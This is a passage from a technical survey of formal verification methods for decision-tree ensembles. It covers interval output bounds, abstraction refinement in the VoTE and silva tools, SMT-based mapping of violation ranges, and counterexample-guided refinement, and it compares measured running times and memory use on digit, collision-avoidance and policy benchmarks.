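2. The tree's output for class j at x is therefore no smaller than the minimum over these leaves and no larger than the maximum.
3. Adding these inequalities over all trees shows that the total score of class j at x lies between Lⱼ(b) and Uⱼ(b).
4. If the post-processing function p preserves order, applying it to all three quantities keeps the inequalities true.

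Step 4 requires that raising some scores, without lowering any, never lowers an output of p. Dividing by the number of trees meets this requirement, as does taking the sigmoid of a single score. The softmax does not, because raising the score of one class lowers the probabilities of the others. The 2019 paper nevertheless describes the softmax as monotonic and applies the theorem to it.

Applying the softmax to the lowest scores of all classes and then to the highest can produce a lower bound that exceeds the upper bound. Suppose the first class always scores 0 and the second scores between 0 and 1. The softmax turns the lowest scores, (0, 0), into (0.5, 0.5) and the highest, (0, 1), into about (0.27, 0.73), so the first class gets a "lower" bound of 0.5 and an "upper" bound of about 0.27. A correct lower bound on the probability of a class combines its own lowest score with the highest scores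 of all the other classes. Stability checks can avoid the problem by comparing the raw sums.

The proof for the raw sums also holds with rounded arithmetic if the verifier adds the tree outputs in the same order and with the same precision as the model. Rounding can make two different numbers equal but never reverses their order. So after each addition, the rounded lower sum is no larger than the model's rounded sum, and the rounded upper sum is no smaller.

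### Where the bound loses precision

For a single tree, both ends of each interval are exact, because each is the output of a leaf that some input in the box reaches. Any loss of precision comes from adding the trees' intervals. The total score reaches its lower bound only if a single input leads to the lowest reachable output in every tree.

In the small ensemble, no input reaches the lower end, −3, because that score belongs to one of the two empty combinations in the enumeration table. The upper end, 7, is exact because the input (5, 5) gives the highest output in all three trees. In general, enumeration finds the minimum over combinations of leaves that share an input in the box, while the lower bound is the minimum over all combinations of reachable leaves, whether or not they share an input.

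Interval arithmetic has this weakness in general. If x lies in [0, 1], interval subtraction gives x − x the range [−1, 1], because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated numbers. Urban and Miné note that each step of a program analysis may lose some precision and that the losses can accumulate. Losses also accumulate as an ensemble grows. Trees 1 and 3 together score at least 2 on every input, but their computed lower bound is −2. With k copies of this pair, the true minimum is 2k and the computed lower bound is −2k, so each copy widens the gap by 4.

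How loose the bound is depends on how often different trees test the same features. Leaves of different trees contradict each other only on a shared feature, so the bound is exact if no feature appears in more than one tree. Having many features therefore tends to tighten the bound, although it makes enumeration infeasible. The bound can still be loose, because a combination of leaves from 25 trees contains 300 pairs, and one contradictory pair makes the lowest combination impossible.

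### Comparing classes by their difference

When there are several classes, the verifier has to show that the original class beats all the others. Ranzato and Zanella compare the intervals of possible scores and discard a class if its highest possible score is below another class's lowest. In their example, four classes have the intervals [4, 6], [0, 2], [5, 7] and [1, 4]. The second class cannot win because the first always scores at least 4, and the fourth cannot win because the third always scores at least 5. Either of the remaining two might win. If the original class is the only one left, the input is stable.

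This rule is sound, but it can fail even for a single tree. Suppose the box reaches two leaves with these outputs:

| Leaf | A | B | C | A − B | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Class A has the highest score at both leaves. Its interval is [0.38, 0.50], while B has [0.30, 0.40] and C has [0.10, 0.32]. The rule discards C but not B, because the intervals of A and B overlap. The overlap comes from comparing A's score at leaf 2 with B's score at leaf 1, although no input reaches both leaves. The difference A − B is either 0.10 or 0.08, so a direct bound on the difference proves that A always scores higher than B.

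For an ensemble that originally predicts A, the verifier computes

Dⱼ(b) = Σₜ min (y_A − yⱼ)

for every other class j, again over the reachable leaves of each tree. If all these numbers are positive, the prediction is A throughout the box. The proof is the same as before, with each leaf's difference taking the place of its score. This bound is never looser than the comparison of intervals. Within each tree, the smallest difference is at least the smallest output for A minus the largest for j, so Dⱼ(b) ≥ L_A(b) − Uⱼ(b). The cost is about the same, because each leaf has one difference per rival class instead of one score per class.

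For a random forest with two classes, the two methods give the same verdict. The probabilities at every leaf add up to 1, so each method in effect checks whether the lower bound on A's average exceeds one half. With the difference bound, the verifier adds differences, whereas the model adds up each class's scores separately and compares the rounded totals. The argument about rounding therefore no longer applies, and the verifier should require Dⱼ(b) to exceed zero by a small safety margin.

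Taking differences does not solve the problem of incompatible trees. The small ensemble's single score already acts as a difference between classes A and B, and its lower bound is still −3.

### Shapes other than boxes

Abstract interpretation can also use shapes other than boxes, such as polyhedra, which are bounded by any finite set of linear inequalities. Urban and Miné describe polyhedra as more precise than intervals but much more demanding of computing resources, and Astrée combines over 40 kinds of abstraction to balance precision against resource use. Octagons lie between boxes and polyhedra. They limit single features and the sums and differences of two features, so they can represent the diagonal line from (3, 3) to (7, 7) exactly. For an image with 784 pixels, a box needs 1,568 numbers, while an octagon can need about 1.2 million.

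Boxes suit tests on single features because they represent the outcome of each test exactly. For example, the test x1 ≤ 5 splits [3, 7] × [3, 7] into [3, 5] × [3, 7] and (5, 7] × [3, 7]. Both pieces are boxes if intervals may exclude an endpoint, as they can in silva. The leaves are boxes too, so a verifier can determine exactly whether a box reaches a leaf by comparing the endpoints of two intervals for each feature.

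Ranzato and Zanella call a kind of shape complete for a test if it can represent both outcomes exactly. Octagons are complete for a test such as x1 − x2 ≤ 3, but boxes are not, because the cut is diagonal. For tests on sums of many features, they suggest a more general shape, the octahedron. Their algorithm works with any shape that is complete for the tests in the trees, and they use boxes for ordinary ensembles.

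A more precise shape would not recover the precision lost when the trees' outputs are added. On the diagonal line, the small ensemble scores 1, 3 or 7, but each tree still reaches both of its leaves, so adding their outputs gives [−3, 7] again. An octagon helps only if a single path tests both features. For example, a leaf for x1 ≤ 4 and x2 > 6 overlaps the square but not the line, so the octagon would rule it out. To reduce the loss between trees, a verifier must consider which leaves of different trees can occur together. Ranzato and Zanella leave abstracting such combinations of paths directly to future work. silva and VoTE instead split a box into smaller ones when its bound is too loose to decide.

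## Refinement, proofs and counterexamples

The first version of VoTE used output bounds and cell enumeration as separate techniques. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani combined them in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2019). Their method first bounds the scores on a large box and splits the box only where the bound is too loose to decide. They presented it as a short recursive algorithm in their 2021 paper.

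### The VoTE algorithm

The algorithm takes a box, a list of the trees it has not yet split on, and a property checker, a small function that encodes the requirement. It works as follows:

1. Compute the conservative output bound of the ensemble on the box.
2. Give the box and the bound to the property checker. It returns Pass if every output within the bound meets the requirement, Fail if none does, and Unsure otherwise.
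3. After a Pass, return true. After a Fail, return false.
4. After an Unsure, take one tree off the list and split the box along that tree's leaves, with one piece for each leaf that the box reaches.
5. Run the algorithm on each piece with the shortened list. Return true if all the pieces return true, and false as soon as one of them returns false.

A tree's output stays in the sum after the tree is removed from the list. Each piece lies inside a single leaf of that tree, so the tree adds one known number to every later bound on that piece, and splitting on it again would change nothing.

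For robustness, the checker uses the bound to find which classes could have the highest score. It returns Pass if the correct class is the only candidate, Fail if the correct class is not a candidate, and Unsure if it is one of several candidates. A stability checker does the same with the originally predicted class. In the small ensemble, which predicts class A for a positive score, this means Pass if the lower bound is above 0 and Fail if the upper bound is below 0.

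### A proof and a counterexample

On the box [3, 7] × [3, 7], the small ensemble has the bound [−3, 7], so the checker returns Unsure. The algorithm then splits the box on tree 1, at x1 = 5.

In the left piece, [3, 5] × [3, 7], tree 1 outputs +3. Trees 2 and 3 can still reach both of their leaves and contribute [−1, 1] and [−1, 3], which gives the bound [1, 7]. In the right piece, (5, 7] × [3, 7], tree 1 outputs −1 and tree 3 can only output +3, so the bound is [1, 3]. Both pieces pass, which proves that (5, 5) is stable. The proof takes three bounds, whereas enumeration visited six cells.

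The second bound is this tight only because it leaves out the leaf of tree 3 that the piece cannot reach. If it included both leaves, it would be [−3, 3], and the algorithm would have to split again.

As in enumeration, the order of the trees matters. One split on tree 3 also settles the question, but splitting on tree 2 first leaves both pieces undecided, with bounds of [−1, 7] and [−3, 5]. The algorithm must then split each piece on another tree, and it computes seven bounds in all, more than the number of cells. VoTE takes the trees in the order they appear in the model file, so a user can change the order by rearranging the file.

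Now suppose that tree 2 outputs −3 instead of −1 when x2 > 6. The algorithm, following the left branch first, goes through these boxes:

| Trees left to split on | Box | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | [3, 7] × [3, 7] | [−5, 7] | Unsure |
| 2, 3 | [3, 5] × [3, 7] | [−1, 7] | Unsure |
| 3 | [3, 5] × [3, 6] | [3, 7] | Pass |
| 3 | [3, 5] × (6, 7] | [−1, 3] | Unsure |
| none | [3, 4] × (6, 7] | [−1, −1] | Fail |

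Every input in the last box has the score 3 − 3 − 1 = −1 and therefore gets class B. Any of these inputs, such as (3.5, 6.5), is a counterexample, so (5, 5) is no longer stable.

The algorithm stops at the first failure, so the box it finds may not contain every counterexample. Here, the inputs in (5, 7] × (6, 7] also score −1. If the algorithm had followed the right branch first, it would have found that box after two splits, without splitting on tree 3.

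### Why the verdict is correct

The algorithm always terminates. Each nested call has one fewer tree on its list than its parent call, so an ensemble of B trees has at most B levels of nested calls below the first. Each tree has finitely many leaves, so each call starts finitely many others. If the list becomes empty, the box lies inside a single leaf of each tree. The lower and upper bounds are then equal, and a stability checker can no longer return Unsure.

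The splits here must follow the trees' own tests. Suppose two trees both test x1 ≤ 1/3. The first outputs +2 on the left and −1 on the right, and the second does the opposite, so the sum is 1 everywhere. But on a box with points on both sides of 1/3, the bound is [−2, 4]. A verifier that kept halving the interval [0, 1] would always have one piece that straddles 1/3, so with exact real numbers it would never finish. A single split on either tree's test gives the exact sum on both sides.

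The verdict "true" is sound. The bound contains every score the ensemble can give on a box, and the checker returns Pass only if all the outputs within the bound meet the requirement, so a box that passes contains no violation. The leaves of a tree cover the whole input space, so the pieces of a split cover the whole box. If none of the pieces contains a violation, neither does the box. Repeating this argument from the smallest boxes up shows that the first box contains no violation.

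The verdict "false" is also reliable. The checker returns Fail only if no output within the bound meets the requirement, and the bound contains the actual score of every input in the box. If the box is not empty, every input in it is therefore a violation. The printed algorithm also makes a call for each leaf that the box does not reach. The piece in such a call is empty, so the call has to return true.

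The algorithm is complete because it always finishes and both of its verdicts are correct. Completeness requires boxes that represent the leaves exactly. If a tool stored the piece (5, 7] as [5, 7], the point x1 = 5 would belong to two leaves of tree 1, and the bound might never shrink to a single output.

Completeness also depends on the property. Under Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's definition of the checker, a box with only one possible output is conclusive for stability but not for every property, although they state that it always is. For example, if the score must be at least x1, a box with score 3 in which x1 runs from 2 to 4 contains some inputs that meet the requirement and some that don't, so the checker returns Unsure with no trees left to split on. For a property like this, the checker has to return Fail when any input in a single-output box breaks the requirement.

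The completeness proof covers only the box that the algorithm receives, not a smaller perturbation set inside it. Splitting further along the trees would not remove a spurious counterexample, which lies in the box but outside that set, although for rotated images splitting the range of angles might.

The depth of the recursion also limits the memory the algorithm needs. The algorithm finishes one piece before it starts the next, so it stores only the boxes on the current path, at most one per level. For 25 trees and 784 pixels, that is at most 26 boxes with 1,568 endpoints each, or about 41,000 numbers. The depth does not limit the running time in the same way, because if every bound is inconclusive until the last tree, the algorithm visits all the cells that enumeration would visit and also computes the bounds.

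### Properties other than stability

The algorithm is not specific to robustness, so a user can verify another requirement by writing a new checker. *VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles)*, the tool's public code repository, includes Python bindings for this purpose.

In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used this method to verify ten requirements for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The system advises a pilot to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Under one requirement, if the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the system must either repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict". The inputs covered by this requirement form the starting box. The checker returns Pass if only these two outputs can be chosen, Fail if neither can, and Unsure otherwise.

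The original training data were not public, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used 45 public neural networks trained on them, each responsible for a different region of the input space. They sampled two million inputs per network and recorded the network's advice. They replaced every sample that violated a requirement, since the networks were known to violate some of them. They then trained gradient boosting machines of 200 trees with depth 10 on half of the samples. All of these models exceeded 95% accuracy on the other half.

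All 45 models met the first requirement. VoTE found that 36 models met the second and 4 violated it. For the third and fourth, 42 models met each and none failed. The remaining six requirements each concerned a single model, and three of these requirements were violated. So models trained on data with no violations still had violations on other inputs, which test accuracy did not reveal. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stress that the ten requirements are only sanity checks, not a safety argument for the system.

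### The search in silva

silva, the tool of Ranzato and Zanella, also splits boxes along the leaves of one tree after another, but it organises the search differently. It keeps a collection of boxes that together cover the starting box, and a set of classes that the ensemble might still predict somewhere on them. For each tree in turn, it goes through the collection and computes the possible classes of every box:

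- If the original class is not among them, silva reports that the input is unstable and returns the box as a set of counterexamples.
- If the original class is the only one, silva keeps the box as it is.
- Otherwise, it replaces the box with the pieces that lie in the different leaves of the current tree.

The input is stable once the original class is the only one left for the whole collection. On the small ensemble, silva would need the same three bounds as VoTE.

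To find counterexamples early, silva uses a best-first search. It scores each box by how likely it is to be a counterexample and takes the highest-scoring box next. Ranzato and Zanella give the formula for this score only in the source code. VoTE uses a simpler rule, following the smaller piece first. However, silva must store all the boxes still waiting, so it can need far more memory than VoTE.

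Ranzato and Zanella prove that silva's verdict is exact for the set the starting box represents, provided that the chosen shape is complete for every test in the trees. Their printed pseudocode needs two corrections for this to hold. It replaces an undecided box with the complete boxes of the leaves it reaches, but it should use only the parts of those boxes that lie inside the undecided box. It also computes the possible classes before each split but not after the last one. For a single tree with two leaves that both predict A, but whose score intervals for A and B overlap, it would split the box and then report instability without checking the pieces. The program itself probably does not have these errors, because when Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran both tools on identical models, the tools reported the same number of robust samples whenever they solved the same number of images.

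Ranzato and Zanella list the ability to output counterexamples as an advantage of silva over VoTE. The algorithm in the 2021 paper returns only true or false, but its property checker receives every failing box and can record it.

### From one counterexample to a range

A box of counterexamples from VoTE or silva contains only violations, but there may be many more outside it. In *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (2019), Sato, Kuruma and colleagues needed a set of ranges that includes every violation, because they wanted to place a filter in front of the ensemble to divert dangerous inputs to other software. Retraining can reduce the number of violations, but they doubted that it could remove all of them.

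An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution, finds the first violation. Every path in a tree becomes an implication. Tree 1 of the small ensemble, for example, becomes "if x1 ≤ 5 then y₁ = 3, and if x1 > 5 then y₁ = −1". The complete formula joins these implications with the sum y = y₁ + y₂ + y₃, the permitted range of inputs and the negation of the property. A solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

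The method then widens the counterexample to a range. For each feature, it takes a thin strip just above the current range and another just below it, and the solver checks whether each strip contains a violation. If so, the strip becomes part of the range; otherwise, the method records it as free of violations. When the range can no longer grow in any direction, the method excludes it from the search and looks for another counterexample. When the solver finds no more, all the violations lie inside the ranges.

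The result depends on the strip width. In the modified small ensemble, the violations fill two boxes, [3, 4] × (6, 7] and (5, 7] × (6, 7]. Starting from (3.5, 6.5) with strips of width 1, the range grows across the violation-free gap between the boxes and ends as [3, 7] × [5.5, 7], which has an area of 6, only 3 of which contains violations. With strips of width 0.04, the first range stops at [3, 4.02] × [5.98, 7], and the second box gets its own range. The narrow strips fit much better but require many more solver calls.

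Sato and colleagues remove harmless inputs from a range that is too large by cutting it along the faces of a violation-free strip that the range has grown past, then dropping the outer pieces that contain no violation. The order of the cuts affects the result. With s features there are 2s faces and (2s)! possible orders, so the method tries a few at random and keeps the one that leaves the smallest volume.

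They tested the method on an ensemble of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 3, which predicted house prices from seven features. The width of a strip was a hundredth of the feature's range in the training data. They checked three properties:

| Property | Result | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living area of at least 7,000 implies a price of at least 500,000 | one violation range, cut to 74% of its volume | 822 | 1,064 s |
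| The price is above 50,000 | two violation ranges | 1,097 | 710 s |
| The price is below 10,000,000 | proved | 1 | 1.5 s |

The range for the first property begins at a living area of 6,977, but the property does not cover houses below 7,000. A filter based on this range would therefore also divert a few houses that cannot violate the property. The permitted inputs included every combination of values between each feature's minimum and maximum, so some of the violations may involve houses that nobody would build.

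A proof needed only one call, so most of the computation goes into mapping the violations. With 190 or more trees, the method did not finish the second property within 24 hours. Sato and colleagues suggest using wider strips in such cases, though this makes the ranges looser.

### Counterexamples as a guide to refinement

All these methods report counterexamples as results, but counterexample-guided abstraction refinement also uses them to determine how to refine the abstraction. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues developed this method for model checking in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). Model checking explores all the states that a program or circuit can reach. There are usually far too many to explore one by one, so the method groups them into abstract states. One abstract state leads to another if at least one state in the first leads to a state in the second.

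The abstract model permits everything the real system can do, and possibly more. The method goes through three steps:

1. Build a first abstraction from the conditions that appear in the program.
2. Check the property on the abstract model. If it holds there, it also holds for the real system. If it does not, the model checker produces an abstract counterexample, such as a path through the abstract states. Test whether the real system can follow this path, and if so, report it.
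3. If the real system cannot follow the path, the counterexample is spurious. Split an abstract state so that the path disappears, and return to step 2.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with twelve states in four groups, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}. The abstract counterexample passes through all four groups in order. To test it, the method follows the real transitions from the initial states. These lead to every state in the second group but only to state 9 in the third, and state 9 has no transition to the fourth. The abstract model contains the last step only because state 7 leads there, and the system cannot reach state 7 along this path. The refinement therefore has to separate states 7 and 9, but can group state 8 with either.

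Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split with the fewest new groups is NP-hard, so they use a faster method that may create more groups than necessary. The process terminates because the system has finitely many states and every split adds a group. This argument does not apply to programs with infinitely many states, and Urban and Miné note that refinement sometimes never ends. They also report that Microsoft has used the method successfully to check Windows device drivers. Clarke and colleagues applied their version to a Fujitsu processor design with about 500 latches, which two other model checkers had failed to verify. After three refinements, it found an error that nobody had noticed.

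VoTE also abstracts, checks and refines in a cycle, but it does not use counterexamples to guide refinement. When a check returns Unsure, VoTE splits on the next tree in the list, regardless of what made the bound too loose, and does not look for a possible violation to test. Any counterexample appears only at the end, as output.

In the small ensemble, the lower bound of −3 comes from one of the two empty combinations of leaves, which acts as a spurious abstract counterexample. Its contradiction is between trees 1 and 3, so a guided verifier would split on one of these first rather than on tree 2. VoTE makes a good choice here only because tree 1 happens to come first. However, testing each combination would take extra time, and a split that removes one spurious combination may leave many others.

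### Policies that act repeatedly

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues use counterexample-guided refinement with tree ensembles in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024). Their ensembles are policies, which choose an action in every state of a system by scoring each action and taking the one with the highest score. They check whether the policy can ever lead from a permitted start state to an unsafe state before it reaches its goal. A proof of stability for single inputs is not enough to settle this, because every action changes the next input.

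The method describes states by a set of predicates, which are linear conditions on the state variables. States in which the same predicates are true form one abstract state. An abstract step connects one abstract state to another if, in at least one state of the first, the policy chooses an action that can lead to the second. If no abstract path connects a start state to an unsafe state, the policy is safe. If such a path exists but the real system cannot follow it, the method refines the set of predicates and tries again.

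Deciding whether an abstract step exists requires searching the trees for a state in a given region where the ensemble selects a given action. Jain and colleagues use Veritas, a verifier built for tree ensembles, for this search. Veritas accepts only boxes as regions, but the predicates also include conditions such as y − x = 3, so they encode these conditions as additional trees.

When x and y are integers within fixed limits, the method adds one tree for each pair of values that breaks the condition. Each tree outputs a penalty for its pair and 0 for everything else. The penalty is the lowest total that any action can have minus the highest, so if the totals lie between −5 and 7, the penalty is −12. An action with this penalty scores at most −5 and cannot beat any other, so the enlarged ensemble prefers the action only in states that meet the condition. The number of extra trees grows exponentially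 with the number of variables in a condition, but most conditions here involve only a few. For real-valued variables, the extra trees cover combinations of intervals between the ensemble's thresholds instead of single values. The same method can penalise actions that are impossible in the current state.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of problem: stacking blocks, transporting packages, storing aircraft parts in racks for Airbus, and steering a small robot past obstacles. They trained ensembles of at most 30 trees to imitate neural networks, and discarded any policy that simulations had already shown to be unsafe. Each verification run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

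Veritas was at least ten times faster than two general-purpose solvers, Z3 and Gurobi, except on the smallest block-stacking problems, where Gurobi was about as fast. The ensembles were almost always faster to verify than the networks they imitated, often by orders of magnitude. Some took seconds to verify, while verification of the corresponding network had not finished after 12 hours. In most cases the ensembles also performed about as well as the networks, though good policies were sometimes hard to learn for the aircraft parts. The selection favoured the ensembles somewhat, because Jain and colleagues preferred shallower and smaller ones among those that performed equally well.

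The comparison with nuXmv, a general model checker, was less one-sided. nuXmv's predicate abstraction ran out of memory on every problem, but some other nuXmv methods were faster than the new method on the aircraft parts and on one variant of the transport problem when the policy could choose only among possible actions. On the robot problem, every nuXmv method ran out of time or memory.

Jain and colleagues checked whether the robot would ever drive into a wall a given number of steps away. One of the two neural networks was unsafe, but the ensembles that imitated it were safe because they turned aside at the last step. The researchers call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded it. Their model of the robot's sensors allows more readings than the real sensors can produce, so a proof of safety also holds in the robot's actual environment, but a collision found in the model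 might be impossible there.

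## Measured limits of abstraction and refinement

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani introduced refinement in a 2019 study, where they ran VoTE with and without it on the same collision and digit problems as before, again on a desktop computer. Without refinement, VoTE enumerated cells. On the six-feature collision problem, refinement cut the running time from 1,637 to 2 seconds for a random forest of 25 trees with depth 15, and from 576 to 5 seconds for a boosted model of the same size.

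The digit problem was harder. The test set contained 10,500 images, and the margin was again one grey level. The comparison of the two versions kept the moving window of 5 × 5 pixels. The version with refinement then ran on all 784 pixels at once. A dash means that a run did not finish within seven hours or, in the last column, that the robustness therefore remained unknown.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Windows, enumeration | Windows, refinement | All pixels, refinement | Robust, windows | Robust, all pixels |
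|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 25 | 5 | 236 s | 46 s | 7 s | 43.0% | 13.6% |
| Random forest | 50 | 5 | 21,041 s | 91 s | 851 s | 50.2% | 14.2% |
| Random forest | 75 | 5 | – | 137 s | – | 54.7% | – |
| Random forest | 25 | 10 | 1,118 s | 55 s | 12 s | 74.8% | 25.7% |
| Random forest | 50 | 10 | – | 88 s | 7,636 s | 80.8% | 31.4% |
| Random forest | 75 | 10 | – | 141 s | – | 82.2% | – |
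| Gradient boosting | 50 | 5 | 122 s | 90 s | 316 s | 60.2% | 12.1% |
| Gradient boosting | 75 | 5 | 191 s | 127 s | 13,239 s | 60.8% | 9.7% |
| Gradient boosting | 50 | 10 | 287 s | 105 s | 23,292 s | 71.0% | 16.0% |
| Gradient boosting | 75 | 10 | 689 s | 183 s | – | 75.1% | – |

With windows, refinement sped up verification most for the forests. Verification was 231 times faster for the forest of 50 trees with depth 5, and it took less than two and a half minutes for each of the three forests that enumeration could not finish. For boosted models, which enumeration already handled quickly, verification was only 1.1 to 3.8 times faster according to the measured times, although the paper's text gives a range of 1.4 to 4.9.

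Without windows, the smallest forests took even less time, probably because VoTE then checks one box per image instead of up to 576. This advantage disappears as trees are added. Increasing a forest from 25 to 50 trees of depth 10 raised the time from 12 to 7,636 seconds, and VoTE could not handle 75. The boosted model with 50 trees of depth 10 took six and a half hours.

The last two columns also show how much the windows weakened the property. For the forest with 25 trees of depth 10, robustness drops from 74.8% to 25.7% when all pixels can change.

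### A few hard images

In one of the slower runs, a single image accounted for 34% of the total time. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani concluded that an evaluation needs many test samples to show the performance a user can expect. A trial on a hundred images could easily miss the image that takes the most time in the full run.

Ranzato and Zanella measured the same imbalance with silva. On a forest of 50 trees with depth 10, silva averaged 0.44 seconds per image overall and 4.36 seconds per image for the slowest tenth, which took up about 99% of the total time. The slowest image took 42 seconds.

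The imbalance can be worse on other data. Ranzato and Zanella tested silva on Sensorless, a data set with 48 measurements of electric drive signals per sample, scaled to between 0 and 1. Each measurement could change by 0.01. For a boosted model of only 25 trees with depth 7, silva verified 99.79% of the 10,000 test samples in under 30 seconds each, but one sample took 23 minutes, about a sixth of the total time. They suggest that such cases may come from the structure of CatBoost's trees, in which a box can reach many more leaves than in a random forest.

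A time limit per image keeps a few hard cases from delaying the rest, but it makes the result less certain because the verifier leaves those images undecided. In 2019, VoTE could not finish verifying a forest of 75 trees with depth 5 in seven hours. With a limit of 60 seconds per image, silva processed a forest of that size in 2.3 hours and reported a robustness of 19.8% ± 0.4 percentage points.

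### VoTE and silva on identical models

In Ranzato and Zanella's own comparison, silva was 1.7 times faster than VoTE on a forest of 50 trees with depth 10, and 6.6 times faster on a boosted model of 100 trees with the same depth. However, the tools verified different models, which had the same training parameters but slightly different accuracies.

In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani repeated the comparison on identical models. They took the ones that Ranzato and Zanella had trained for silva, converted them for VoTE and gave both tools 60 seconds per image. The tools measure their own running time in different ways, so an external program recorded the time and the peak memory instead. All pixels could change by up to one grey level. These are the results for seven of the ten models on a single core of a cluster computer:

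| Model | Trees | Depth | Time, silva | Time, VoTE | Memory, silva | Memory, VoTE | Unsolved, silva | Unsolved, VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 25 | 10 | 51 s | 21 s | 4,479 MB | 96 MB | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 50 | 5 | 1,680 s | 1,234 s | 52,745 MB | 67 MB | 9 | 6 |
| Random forest | 50 | 10 | 6,664 s | 4,101 s | 51,344 MB | 127 MB | 33 | 20 |
| Random forest | 75 | 5 | 9,710 s | 7,860 s | 51,328 MB | 68 MB | 91 | 84 |
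| Gradient boosting | 50 | 10 | 2 s | 2 s | 81 MB | 141 MB | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting | 100 | 10 | 136 s | 83 s | 9,591 MB | 155 MB | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting | 150 | 10 | 7,745 s | 6,795 s | 34,589 MB | 231 MB | 73 | 68 |

VoTE was now 1.6 times faster on both model sizes where silva had been ahead. The differences in time are modest, and smallest where both tools perform poorly. In the slowest run, on the forest of 75 trees, VoTE was 1.2 times faster. Its 84 unsolved images took 60 seconds each, which accounts for 5,040 of the 7,860 seconds, or nearly two thirds.

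The tools differ far more clearly in memory use. In the same run, silva used 755 times as much memory as VoTE. Because VoTE stores only the boxes on its current path, its memory use depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the difficulty of the images. It used 65 MB for a forest of 25 trees with depth 5, which took 3 seconds, and 68 MB for the forest of 75 trees, which took more than two hours.

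### What 32 cores can gain

Low memory use makes it practical to verify many images at once. If 32 copies of silva each peaked at 51 GB, they would need about 1,600 GB, but the cluster's computers had at most 384 GiB each. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore ran only VoTE on 32 cores. Its longest runtime fell from 7,860 to 296 seconds, a 26.5-fold speed-up, while its peak memory rose only from 68 to 104 MB.

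The paper calls the speed-up near-linear, which is fair for the two longest runs, but the forests of 50 trees became only about 15 and 16 times faster. One reason is that each image stays on a single core. When an image uses its full 60 seconds, the run takes at least that long, so the forest with depth 5, which took 1,234 seconds on one core, could not have become more than 21 times faster. Without a time limit, an image that accounts for 34% of the work would limit the speed-up to about 3 times, however many cores were available. A verifier could avoid this by splitting the box of a hard image and giving the pieces to different cores.

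The parallel runs also left more images undecided, 95 instead of 84 in the slowest run and 36 instead of 20 for the forest of 50 trees with depth 10. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani believe the cores interfered with each other. More hardware also does little to offset the exponential growth in verification time. In the 2019 runs on all pixels, going from 25 to 50 trees multiplied the time by about 120 at depth 5 and about 640 at depth 10. If each added tree multiplies the time by the same factor, a 26.5-fold speed-up allows 13 to 17 more trees in the same time.

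### Two seconds or six and a half hours

A boosted model of 50 trees with depth 10 took VoTE 23,292 seconds in 2019 and 2 seconds in 2021. Both papers name the same release of the tool, 0.2.1. The cluster was faster than the desktop computer, but nowhere near ten thousand times faster. Ranzato and Zanella's comparison provides a third measurement, because they also ran VoTE on models of this size:

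| 50 trees, depth 10 | 2019 study | Ranzato and Zanella's run of VoTE | 2021 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted model, time | 23,292 s | 5 s | 2 s |
| Boosted model, accuracy | 95.7% | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| Boosted model, robustness | 16.0% | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| Random forest, time | 7,636 s | 7,704 s | 4,101 s |
| Random forest, robustness | 31.4% | 31.4% | 30.2% |

The accuracy and robustness figures in the last column are those silva had produced for the reused models. The forests behave similarly in all three columns, so the gap between the boosted models cannot be due to the computers or the tool. The boosted models themselves must differ, although they are the same size and have almost the same accuracy.

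The papers document one difference in training, the learning rate, which scales each new tree's correction. Ranzato and Zanella used CatBoost's default. In their other 2019 paper, on enumeration, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani raised the rate to 0.5 because the default had given poor accuracy on their problems. The refinement study does not state its learning rate. None of these papers compares verification times for the same ensemble trained at two learning rates, so the cause of the discrepancy remains open. The 2021 paper does not comment on the discrepancy.

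Törnblom, in *Formal Reasoning about Input-Output Relations of Tree Ensembles*, a summary of his doctoral research, writes that the number of trees and their depths primarily determine the complexity. This describes the trend among models from a single training set-up, but models of the same size from different set-ups can differ in complexity by a factor of more than ten thousand. The claim that a verifier "scales to 50 trees" therefore means little without the training details, and a fair comparison of two verifiers has to use the same trained models.

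### Aircraft collision avoidance

The ensembles for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance prototype, had 200 trees of depth 10, more than any of the digit models above, but were much easier to verify. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani measured an average of about a second per model on a single core for eight of the ten requirements, with a peak memory of about 208 MB. The model for the seventh requirement took half a minute, and the model for the eighth, which governs the advice that may follow a weak left turn, took 634 seconds.

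These models take only a few inputs, such as the speeds of the aircraft and the distance between them. There are at most 2²⁰⁰⁰ leaf combinations, or about 10⁶⁰², but nearly all of them are empty. Each CatBoost tree has at most ten different tests, so 200 trees have at most 2,000 thresholds. Spread over five features, for example, these thresholds divide the input space into at most 401⁵ cells, or about 10¹³. That is still far too many to visit in a second, so the bounds must have settled most of them in large groups.

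These models had a learning rate of 0.5, so a high learning rate alone does not make a boosted ensemble slow to verify, at least when there are few inputs.

Verification time also depends on the requirement. The seventh and eighth requirements each concerned a single model of the same size, but the eighth took about 20 times as long. VoTE had to cover the whole starting box to prove the eighth, but it could stop at the first failing box for the seventh, which was false. This cannot be the only reason for the gap, because VoTE also proved the fifth and tenth requirements, and those took about a second.

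### Bugs, file formats and rounding

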